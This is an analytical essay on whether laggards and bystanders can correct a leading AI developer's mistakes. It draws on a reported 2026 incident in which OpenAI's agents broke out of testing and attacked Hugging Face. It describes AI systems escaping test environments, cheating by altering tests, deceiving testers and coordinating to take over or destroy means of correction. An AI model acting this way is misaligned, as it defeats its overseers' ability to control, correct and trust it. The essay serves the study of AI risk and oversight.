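# Can weaker actors correct the mistakes of the leader in a technological race?

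## What it means to correct another developer's mistake

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its computers. It stopped the intrusion but could not say in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) whose model was behind the attack. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026), a far more capable developer, announced that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test.

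The episode is a small example of a general problem. In a race to build a powerful technology, the leading developer can make a mistake that harms people who had no say in it, most of whom have much weaker technology than the developer. Can they still correct the mistake?

A technological race is a competition in which several firms or states work towards the same powerful technology and each expects to lose something important if another gets there first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the version that worries students of international relations. Some people believe that the first country to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, could dominate all the others. That belief may be enough to set the United States and China against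 each other. Rendall and his colleagues doubt that China is racing for superintelligence yet. So one side can cut corners to beat an opponent that is not racing.

The leader is the developer, firm or state with the most capable version of the technology at a given time. A laggard is a competitor that is behind the leader. A bystander does not compete but can still be harmed by what the competitors do. Nearly everyone in the world is a bystander, as Hugging Face was in July.

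Two measures describe how far a laggard is behind the leader. The capability gap is how much more the leader's technology can do than the laggard's. Lead time is how long the laggard would need to reach the leader's present capability. A laggard that steals the leader's designs may face a wide capability gap but a lead time of only weeks, and Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to make any advantage in AI short-lived. Rendall and colleagues also point out that nobody can count AI the way one counts planes or missiles, and that current assessments of what it can do are imprecise. Competitors may therefore disagree about who the leader is.

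### Serious mistakes and irrecoverable ones

A serious mistake is a decision or failure by a developer that causes large harm to others, whether or not anyone can undo it. There are three kinds of serious mistake, and the most important difference between them for correction is how much the leader wants the harm to stop.

In an accident, such as the July break-in, the technology does damage that nobody at the developer chose. Once the leader knows, it usually has every reason to help. In a bad decision to deploy, the developer releases the technology on purpose but misjudges the effects, for example by selling access to a model that turns out to write working attacks on hospital software. Its revenue and reputation are then tied to its original judgement, and it may argue for months that the judgement was sound. In a lasting concentration of power, the technology may work exactly as its makers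 intended, but one firm, state or small group gains a hold over others and keeps it, which the leader does not see as a mistake. A mild case would be a monopoly that a court can still break up. Rendall and colleagues consider an extreme case, in which a state's AI puts it at the top of a hierarchy of states that previously had no superior.

Any of these can be irrecoverable, meaning that afterward nobody can undo or contain the harm. An accident would be irrecoverable if an AI system copied itself onto so many machines that no one could ever find and switch off all of them. A decision to deploy would be irrecoverable if a developer published a model that helped novices make a contagious pathogen, and the pathogen spread despite every vaccine and quarantine. Concentrated power is still recoverable in this sense if the ruler could step down, even if the ruled have little hope of that happening.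 It would be irrecoverable if a ruling group handed the army and the police to automated systems built to refuse any later order to stand down, even from the group itself.

How severe a mistake is and whether it can be corrected are separate questions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) studies loss of control, roughly the situation in which humans can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It places twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes: how many people an event harms and how badly, and how difficult the harm is to interrupt. It distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" is some harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control is great harm that people can contain at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is both maximally severe and permanent, such as human extinction. An irrecoverable mistake is as permanent as strict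 loss of control, but it can be less severe.

Whether a leader's mistake is irrecoverable may also depend partly on what other people built before it happened. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) sorts scenarios by whether regaining control is "extremely costly" or "impossible". He argues that preparation can move a scenario out of the impossible class, for instance by letting humans shut down power plants physically, in a way no software can override.

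### The five steps of correction

Correction means noticing a mistake, tracing it to its source, getting someone to act, containing the harm and repairing it. Computer security specialists use a similar list, which Gruetzemacher summarises as detection, verification, response (containing the threat, then eliminating it) and recovery. His list has no separate step for getting someone to act, probably because such lists were developed inside organisations whose security teams already control the affected machines. An outsider who wants to correct a leader has no such control inside the leader's organisation.

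Noticing a mistake requires information, which victims often have first because the harm happens to them. It does not require the leader's capability, and having that capability does not guarantee noticing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) examines the use of publicly available information to detect loss of control, which could help people with no access to a developer notice problems. But a flaw inside a system that only the developer uses may leave no public trace until it does damage, and a group that is quietly gathering power has reason to hide it.

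Tracing also takes information, but the leader holds much of it. Reading logs and ruling out other culprits takes some skill, but access is scarcer. In the July case, each side held half of the evidence. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Even invited investigators see only what the leader lets them see. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. A regulator with a legal right to the records would need neither an invitation nor a frontier model.

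A victim of the leader's mistake can disconnect its own servers and call the authorities, but it has no authority to halt the leader's next training run. To do that, it has to persuade someone who can act, who may be the leader, a court, a regulator, a supplier that can withhold parts, or a government that can send police to a data centre. Competition makes persuasion harder. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) read David Collingridge, a British scholar who wrote on the social control of technology from the late 1970s, as arguing that rivalry between firms or nations narrows the options people consider and makes those with influence think less critically. In a race, the leader can also answer any request to stop by saying that the laggards will not stop.

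Equal capability may start to matter when the task is to contain the harm, though not always. Gruetzemacher's targets for containment are the things an AI system depends on, including data centres, networks and electricity. Cutting the power to a building takes electricians and a lawful order. Hugging Face contained the July intrusion on its own servers even though it was far behind OpenAI in capability. Containment is harder when the system adapts. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the example of a superintelligent hacker, against which the only adequate defence might be a superintelligent defender. In that case, a bystander with ordinary tools could not stop it. The essay also lists things that could help without matching the attacker's capability, such as tools whose workings humans can verify and fields in which defence is easier than attack.

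Repair takes money, skill and often patience. Sometimes only the leader has the necessary skill. Outsiders can't retrain a model whose parameters the leader keeps secret, although they can rebuild what the model damaged. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, objects that a correctable technology is itself expensive, because someone has to pay for the monitoring, for each error and for the time it takes to correct it. That seems correct, and it means that a poor bystander can have all the information it needs and still be unable to complete the repair.

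A laggard or bystander therefore does not need to match the leader's capability to notice a mistake, trace it or get someone to stop it. At those steps, it more often lacks access or authority than capability. It does need capability equal to the leader's when the harm comes from a system that resists containment, or when the only possible repair is to the leader's technology.

### The time condition

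All of this has to happen before it is too late. Correction succeeds only if the time to notice, trace and act is shorter than the time until the harm can no longer be undone:

time to notice + time to trace + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

"Act" covers both getting someone to move and containing the harm. Repair can take years, provided that containment came in time.

Suppose outsiders need 3 days to notice a mistake, 5 to trace it and 10 to get a government to shut the system down, and the harm becomes irreversible after 14 days. They need 18 days in total, so they are 4 days too late. Even if they noticed the mistake instantly, they would need 15 days. They would succeed if they halved the time it takes to get the shutdown, which would cut the total to 13 days, or if something slowed the harm so that it became irreversible only after 19 days. These numbers are invented,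 but in real cases too, effort spent on the wrong step may make no difference to the outcome.

Computer security has long had the same rule. In Cyber Defense Magazine, Winn Schwartau states it as P > D + R, meaning that a protection must hold for longer than it takes to detect an attack and then respond. His example is a jewellery shop with an alarm. Detection takes about a second and the police need two minutes, so the robbers have 121 seconds, and a window is worth buying only if it resists them for longer than that.

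Nuclear inspectors apply a seemingly stricter version of this standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to convert various materials into the metal parts of a bomb, and its inspectors use these estimates when deciding how soon they must be able to detect that material has been diverted.

| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
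| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium oxide and similar compounds | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium, natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes the agency's rule that detection time should roughly match conversion time. This leaves little room to meet the time condition. If detection takes the whole conversion time, diplomats can act only during the days needed to transport the material and assemble the device, which the estimates of conversion time leave out.

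The simple sum describes the worst case, in which each step waits for the previous one to finish. Steps can overlap, as they did in July, when Hugging Face contained the intrusion before anyone had traced it. People can also decide some things beforehand. Gruetzemacher warns that some incidents could unfold faster than humans make decisions, and for those without an intelligent adversary he proposes automatic circuit-breakers like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. People would then argue about authority before an emergency instead of during it, which would remove most of the 10 days in the invented example.

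Lead time affects whether the condition is met when a step requires the leader's capability. Within 14 days, a developer four months behind the leader cannot supply a defence that needs this capability, even if it is willing, unless somebody gives it the leader's tools.

The terms also depend on one another. Collingridge's dilemma of control is that people can easily steer a young technology but do not yet know what harm it will do, and that by the time they know, control has become "costly and slow". Evidence of a mistake may therefore arrive when the mistake is already hard to reverse. Mistakes can also come in series. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* describes two AI systems that escape, without coordinating, from their developers in different countries. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control after the first before they face the second, but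 if they are a few days apart, people face both at once. A correction that meets its deadline for one mistake can fail if the next one comes too soon.

### Whose second chance

A second chance exists when, after a serious mistake, someone can still change course and avoid the worst outcome. The world has one if anyone, leader or not, can still prevent that outcome. The leader has one if it survives its mistake with the means and the will to do better. A laggard has one if, after the leader's mistake, it is still in the race or can still influence how the race goes.

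Some parties can get a second chance when others do not. Suppose that a leader's system damages the power grids of several small countries, and a court then bankrupts the leader. The leader cannot try again, and the affected countries had no second chance to avoid their losses, but the world can still avoid a repetition. A laggard, now without competitors, has a second chance to win, but it may never look into what went wrong and so may not be more careful. *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* stresses that developers do learn from failures short of catastrophe, for example by catching an AI system trying to take power, but such learning helps the world only if the lesson reaches whoever leads next.

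There are four views on how far weaker actors can correct the leader's mistakes. The first is that the leader's worst mistake can't be corrected, because the leader may make it while holding a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. The second is that close followers can repair the damage because they are nearly as skilled as the leader. The third is that weaker states and firms can force a correction through law or by controlling something the leader needs. The fourth is that it would be better to have a careful leader so far ahead that it can go slowly without being overtaken. These views differ on how long the harm stays reversible, whether authority can substitute for capability, and whether a narrow gap between the leader and its followers causes more mistakes than it corrects.

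## The view that a leader's gravest mistake cannot be corrected

The best-known defenders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. They write about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers first published in 2022, Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try". Alignment means giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. The first critical try is the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if its goals are wrong. Yudkowsky expects that people would solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, as scientists usually do, but they can't retry if the first failure kills them.

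The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. An AI system that nobody controls could hold such an advantage, but so could a state or a firm whose AI works perfectly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) are referring to states when they warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advances in AI could "rupture the balance of power".

Together, these ideas make an argument with four premises:

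1. At some point, an AI system will be able to defeat all opposition if it tries.
2. Tests on weaker systems do not show how that system will behave.
3. If it behaves badly, the failure removes the people who would have learned from it.
4. Weaker actors, with their weaker AI, cannot reverse the result.

All four claims matter when an AI system escapes control. If a leader instead uses an obedient AI to dominate everyone else, the argument requires only that nobody can defeat the leader or reverse what it has done. Tests don't matter in this case, because the AI does what the leader wants. The victims are alive and know what went wrong, but they have no power to change it. This version of the argument assumes less about AI than the escape version, but it also assumes a leader who is willing to dominate.

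### Whether one system could defeat everyone

MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI admits that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to plan well enough to need few. It also points to Go, where AI went in one year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one. But Go is a favourable example, because its rules never change and a program can play millions of practice games against itself at no risk. A system designing a weapon would have to work in a world it can't simulate exactly.

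In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it is not obvious that any AI system will ever be able to take over alone. He also thinks people should try to prevent any system from gaining that ability. No human can take over the world today without the cooperation of other humans, and the same might stay true of each AI system if defences keep improving and no system gets too far ahead. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts this sort of world, in which many AI systems compete and cooperate in a fairly stable balance, with a world that has one dominant AI.

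But many of the defences in such a world would themselves be AI systems. If systems B, C and D are all that stops system A from taking over, then the four of them might be able to take over together. Carlsmith therefore separates four situations:

| Which AI systems would have to seek power for humans to lose control | How people might prevent this situation |
|---|---|
| One system, acting alone | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
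| Several systems that coordinate | Rely less on AI to guard against AI, and deny the systems private ways to communicate |
| Several systems within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication is not enough |
| Several systems over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next one |

Carlsmith thinks it likely that, if AI development continues unabated, some group of systems will eventually be able to take over by coordinating. Even systems that can't communicate might act at about the same time, either because a war makes every attempt more likely to succeed or because one system's visible attempt gives the others a reason to join in.

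In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares say the danger begins when one superintelligence, or a set of them, could kill everyone. Spreading power over many systems therefore protects people from a single system that goes wrong, but much less so if the systems share a flaw, which seems likely when competing developers use similar training methods.

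### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

Critics also object that the power of AI will grow gradually, giving others time to respond to the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He uses "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough to dominate everyone else during and after the Industrial Revolution. With progress that much faster, he reasoned, the necessary lead may shrink in proportion, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common today.

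Kokotajlo argues that no country conquered the whole world during the Industrial Revolution because rivals had decades to copy or steal a leading country's inventions. A company in a soft takeoff would only have to keep its ideas secret for a few years, or even months.

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a key step of this argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. A simple formula relates the two:

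lead time = ideas the follower still lacks ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas and the follower gains 100 ideas a year, so the leader is 3 years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give the leader a lead of only 0.3 years. The table compares these invented leads with the leads that Kokotajlo guesses would be decisive.

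| Pace of progress | Lead needed to dominate | Lead from 300 secret ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 0.3 years (under 4 months) |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 years | 0.03 years (about 11 days) |

However fast progress is, the leader has a tenth of the lead it needs to dominate, so faster progress alone does not bring it closer.

The result is different if developers keep all their discoveries secret. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Likewise, a leader that was 3 years ahead would stay 3 years ahead, while the lead needed to dominate would shrink to 3 years or less. If instead 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the follower gets them too, and the lead in time shrinks quickly.

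The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends on how much progress happens in private. Kokotajlo guesses that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Secrecy may fail, however. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called it "quite plausible" that China might steal the parameters of a leading American model. Finding out whether any developer has a long enough lead today requires measurement.

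According to Kokotajlo, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but does not think a company could. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not fight a government if it can gain control of it, for instance by lobbying with the help of AI. He also grants that whoever holds a decisive advantage may be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or may try and fail.

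Kokotajlo has since shifted his focus from decisive advantages to points of no return, after which people can no longer avert a bad outcome. The second concept seems better for judging whether a mistake can be corrected. For example, a government might depend so heavily on one company's AI that it could no longer refuse the company anything, long before the company could defeat it by force.

### What tests on weaker systems can show

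MIRI compares testing an AI that can't take over to testing a would-be ruler who has power only in a board game and knows he is being watched. The observer would learn almost nothing from good behaviour, because an ambitious liar would behave well too. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls this the King Lear problem, after Shakespeare's king, who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him, only for them to turn on him.

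A system can also surprise its makers without deceiving anyone. In 1993, NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to go into orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked into the feed lines during eleven months of weightless flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced such a long period of weightlessness. Yudkowsky uses the case to argue that even careful engineers who know the relevant physics can fail to predict what will happen in real conditions. NASA also understood its probe far better than anyone understands the internal workings of an AI system.

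In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky also roughly estimates how many problems will appear late. He expects that an AI will at some point behave well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, around half of all the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it. He offers this timing only as a guess in the absence of better information. MIRI cites experiments in which AI systems have already begun to deceive testers, though not skilfully, so on this estimate about half of the problems are still to come. Yudkowsky accepts that researchers could provoke some of the later problems early to study them, but only if they correctly predicted them.

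*A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares describe accidents in reactors and spacecraft but leave out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. The criticism is fair, because a list of accidents shows that careful people sometimes fail but not how often.

Carlsmith argues that having only one try at superintelligence is alarming only if there is a substantial chance that it will go wrong. Any action is a critical try relative to some assumption. Someone who sips from a bottle of water gets one chance to be right that it does not contain a deadly poison, and will learn nothing if it does, but nobody minds because the water is almost certainly safe. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as they did when they landed on the moon by practising in conditions similar enough to the real ones.

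*Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* adds that good theory can replace practice. Engineers don't need to build the same bridge a hundred times to know it is safe, and physicists worked out before the first nuclear explosion that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. But the engineers and physicists had equations to rely on, and there is no comparable theory of how a trained AI will behave.

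A more promising objection is that nobody has to jump straight from weak systems to superintelligence. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers start with AI systems that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months. Those systems would build successors that can be trusted with 24-month tasks, which would build their own successors, and so on. No system would have to align one much more capable than itself. The systems would become harder to check, but more AI labour would be available to check them.

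A critic replied in the essay's comments that the plan assumes the first system is already trustworthy. At the time, Anthropic's Claude models still cheated on hour-long programming tasks. People can detect such cheating automatically, for example by checking whether the model changed the tests it had to pass. It would be much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI system had really made it more obedient.

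A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* replies more generally that, however gradual the progress, at some point a failure kills the people who would have studied it, and what they learned before that point still has to be true after it. This is correct, but it doesn't establish how much changes at that point, and taking small steps should reduce the change. MIRI's research leaders therefore seem overconfident in putting the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

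Even a much lower estimate would be frightening. A commenter on *The Problem* thinks a takeover would be a third as likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became superintelligent. Applied to MIRI's figure, that reduction would leave a 30 per cent chance of takeover.

The danger also grows with the number of developers. MIRI expects that two years after the leader becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. If each of the six had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent. People who hold this view therefore see laggards mainly as more actors who could make the same mistake. Yudkowsky thinks the first developer to succeed would have to use its AI to stop all the others.

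### Whether anyone could learn from the failure or reverse it

In November 1982, NASA sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander that had been working on Mars for six years. The update was supposed to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. No further update could reach the lander, and NASA never regained contact. Yudkowsky concludes that a means of correction gives limited protection if a mistake can destroy it. An AI with the wrong goals would have a reason to destroy the means of correction deliberately, because anyone who can switch the AI off or change its goals could stop it from achieving the goals it has now.

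Yudkowsky also compares superintelligence to the fall of France. Before the Second World War, French commanders expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move up their own troops. The Germans got through fast enough to win, and France had no chance to build better defences and try again. In terms of the time condition, the harm became irreversible before the French could act.

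Yet Allied armies reversed it four years later by driving the Germans out of France. They could do so because Germany had not conquered Britain or the United States. The comparison therefore supports Yudkowsky only if a superintelligence would leave nobody able to do what the Allies did.

MIRI gives several reasons to expect that the leader's gravest mistake could not be corrected. A superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. It could prepare many attempts at once, and only one would have to succeed. People who recognised the danger might not be able to persuade governments to act, and the more the economy depended on AI, the more a shutdown would cost. Help from a laggard's AI would be risky, because if the laggard had used the same training methods as the leader, it would have no more reason than the leader to trust its own AI.

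These reasons are strongest for a system far more capable than its opponents, and weaker for one that is only somewhat better than humans and still needs data centres and electricity that people control. Carlsmith thinks that blocking secret communication between AI systems could be an important defence against systems at that stage, though he doubts it would work against highly superintelligent ones.

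A human leader who wants to dominate has a different weakness, which is dependence on soldiers, officials and suppliers, any of whom might refuse to obey. Carlsmith notes that some groups of people could already seize power if they all worked together, and he asks how much our comfort about them depends on their good intentions and how much on other things. If AI could do the work of the soldiers and officials, the leader would no longer need their consent. Until then, weaker actors have something to bargain with, even if their technology is much worse.

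MIRI thinks outsiders can make a difference, but only if they act before anyone builds a superintelligence. *The Problem* calls for an international "off switch". Governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and settle in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI does not think oversight by the United States and a few close allies would be enough. It adds that these arrangements would also help with smaller accidents, so a government could support them without believing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

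### What warnings outsiders would get

If this view is correct, outsiders will get no serious warning they can use, or will get one too late. In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of their online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." They argue that a system able to take over would not make a clumsy attempt that left people time to shut it down. Warnings would have to come from much weaker AI, and people might misunderstand them. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might argue that they now had to hurry to build an AI to defend against pandemics.

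People may also be unable to find out what went wrong. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA identified the probable causes, including damaged wiring and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Yudkowsky and Soares count 15 successes in the next 16 missions. AI developers cannot yet trace misbehaviour to its cause, because they train their systems instead of designing each part. They usually retrain the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

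Even a clear warning may not lead to action. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* says that a useful warning must, among other things, be likely to occur and come early enough for people to react. It concludes that there may never be a warning that produces an appropriate response. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a warning about AI with COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but governments did not ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some officials already wanted to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a warning about AI will be useful only if people in government have prepared for it.

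The three other views imply that at least some grave mistakes will become visible while somebody can still correct them. This disagreement is difficult to test before a catastrophe. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* quotes a complaint by Mechanize, an AI company, that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. The complaint has some force, because if no AI system tries to take over, the systems may be safe or they may be waiting for a better opportunity.

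In a race, however, waiting is risky for a system with goals of its own. It might expect its developer to replace it within months with a stronger model that has different goals. An attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success could then be better than none. So if AI systems do develop such goals, a race with frequent new models should produce some early attempts that fail. If outsiders caught and reversed a serious attempt by a highly capable system, and developers then found and removed the cause, that would be strong evidence against this view. July's break-in at Hugging Face is much weaker evidence, because Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to survive the failures of systems well short of superintelligence.

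## The view that close followers can repair a leader's mistakes

If a leader's mistake leaves people alive and with time to act, someone still has to repair it. Many writers on AI expect the leader's rivals to do much of the repair, so they want several developers of similar strength and wide access to what those developers build.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI need not be one system with goals of its own. Developers could build many services, each limited to a task, and use some to check the others. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in *My techno-optimism* (2023) speeding up protective technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of those that help attackers. He was less sure about relying on a balance between many AI developers, which he feared would be unstable. Defenders of open-weight models, whose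 trained parameters anyone can download and run, add that many outsiders can look for faults in them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued this in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), though Meta has since wavered about publishing its best models.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought examines what would change if the West merged its leading AI developers into a single project. It guesses that the merger would do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power, but it calls the question very unclear and warns readers against confidence in the merger.

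### What a follower can do

To find out why a system failed, an investigator changes one thing at a time and checks whether the failure comes back. A rival with similar technology can do this on its own machines, without the leader's permission. There is some evidence that rivals can rebuild a leader's work from outside. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers followed within months, some with much less computing power. But these teams were reproducing an ability, not a fault. If a fault comes from data that only the leader has, the rival's copy will work properly, though that would still suggest to investigators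 that they should look at the data.

Followers can also defend people with a system slightly older than the leader's. Much defensive work consists of reading logs and finding weak points in code, and Hugging Face used an open-weight model for part of its response in July. Two security companies tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it did about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding vulnerabilities. It did much worse at building attacks. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave models known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scored how far they got towards a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos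 Preview 57 per cent. If this pattern holds, a follower's model could be good enough to investigate attacks that it could not carry out itself.

Customers who no longer trust the leader's model can switch. A hospital, for example, could move to another developer's model or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no supplier can alter or withdraw it. Switching may also save money. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and $46 with GLM-5.2. The threat of losing customers should make a leader fix faults that customers care about. But it does little to protect people who aren't customers, and it depends on customers being able to tell a safe model from an unsafe one.

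A rival also has a motive to expose the leader. Forethought points out that if there were only one project, fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the incentive to reveal malpractice. Its most worrying example is a secret loyalty, in which someone inside a project has trained the AI to serve one person or faction while it appears to serve everybody. Congress or the courts could in principle supervise a single project, but Forethought thinks a powerful project could later escape that supervision more easily than it could escape competitors. However, a rival can examine only what the leader releases, gains from exaggerating what it finds, and has little reason to publicise a fault that its own system shares.

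Users can switch away from the leader only if a rival offers a good enough alternative, and rivals can expose the leader's mistakes only if they can understand the evidence. Rivals must be close behind the leader to diagnose a new kind of fault or defend against its system.

### How close the followers are

The nearest followers are other companies that keep their models' parameters private. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its data up to late May 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159, Google's about 157 and Anthropic's about 156, with overlapping margins of error. The index has recently climbed by about 14 points a year, so a three-point gap represents less than three months of progress. On this evidence, a leader among the large American companies has had close followers, at least in released models.

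Open-weight models matter more to bystanders, who can run them without anyone's consent. To measure their lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It used a generous standard, recalculating the uncertain scores many times from resampled test results and counting the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. The lag is four months by this standard, and six if the open-weight model's best-estimate score has to be higher.

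AISI studied only hacking. It gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and several simulated company networks to attack. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done equally well. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI regards them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there are fewer of them.

*How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and separates public tests from private ones, whose questions the testers don't publish. It measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* added a newer figure for hacking, based on Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

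| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all subjects, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, all subjects | About 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models*, private tests | 8–10 months |
| AISI, hacking | 4 months on short tasks, up to 7 on simulated networks |
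| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |

Four months is therefore near the bottom of the range. Epoch AI's own index also suggests a longer gap. The average gap was 8 points, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Private tests probably give a better estimate, because developers can't train on them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 percentage points on a public programming test, but by 38 on one that CAISI had built and kept private. Tests may also overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower the scores.

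The measurements also show different trends. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so by its measure the gap in hacking has narrowed. *How far behind are open models* finds that the overall gap has grown since January 2025. Both findings could be right, since AISI's covers only hacking, which is one of many skills that make up the overall gap.

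These figures all measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. Repair depends on how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which has to be forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both lags for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the first measure, but the forecast was that Moonshot would need nearly nine months from Mythos Preview's release in April to match that model. The forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on trends that may not last, but a large jump by the leader will always make the time needed to catch up longer than the lag measured by looking back.

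### What shortens a lead and what lengthens it

Followers catch up fastest by learning from the leader's products. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. In an example from Epoch AI, a model with 32 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 73 per cent on a mathematics competition test, against R1's 80 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 29 per cent. So distillation works well unless the new model is much smaller than the original. It also takes little data. About 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax, a Chinese developer, may have taken 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

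Developers complain about this, though outsiders can rarely check the complaints. One of the security companies that tested GLM-5.2 suggested to Axios that Z.ai had distilled it from two American models, and Z.ai did not reply. Google alleges that one actor sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its methods.

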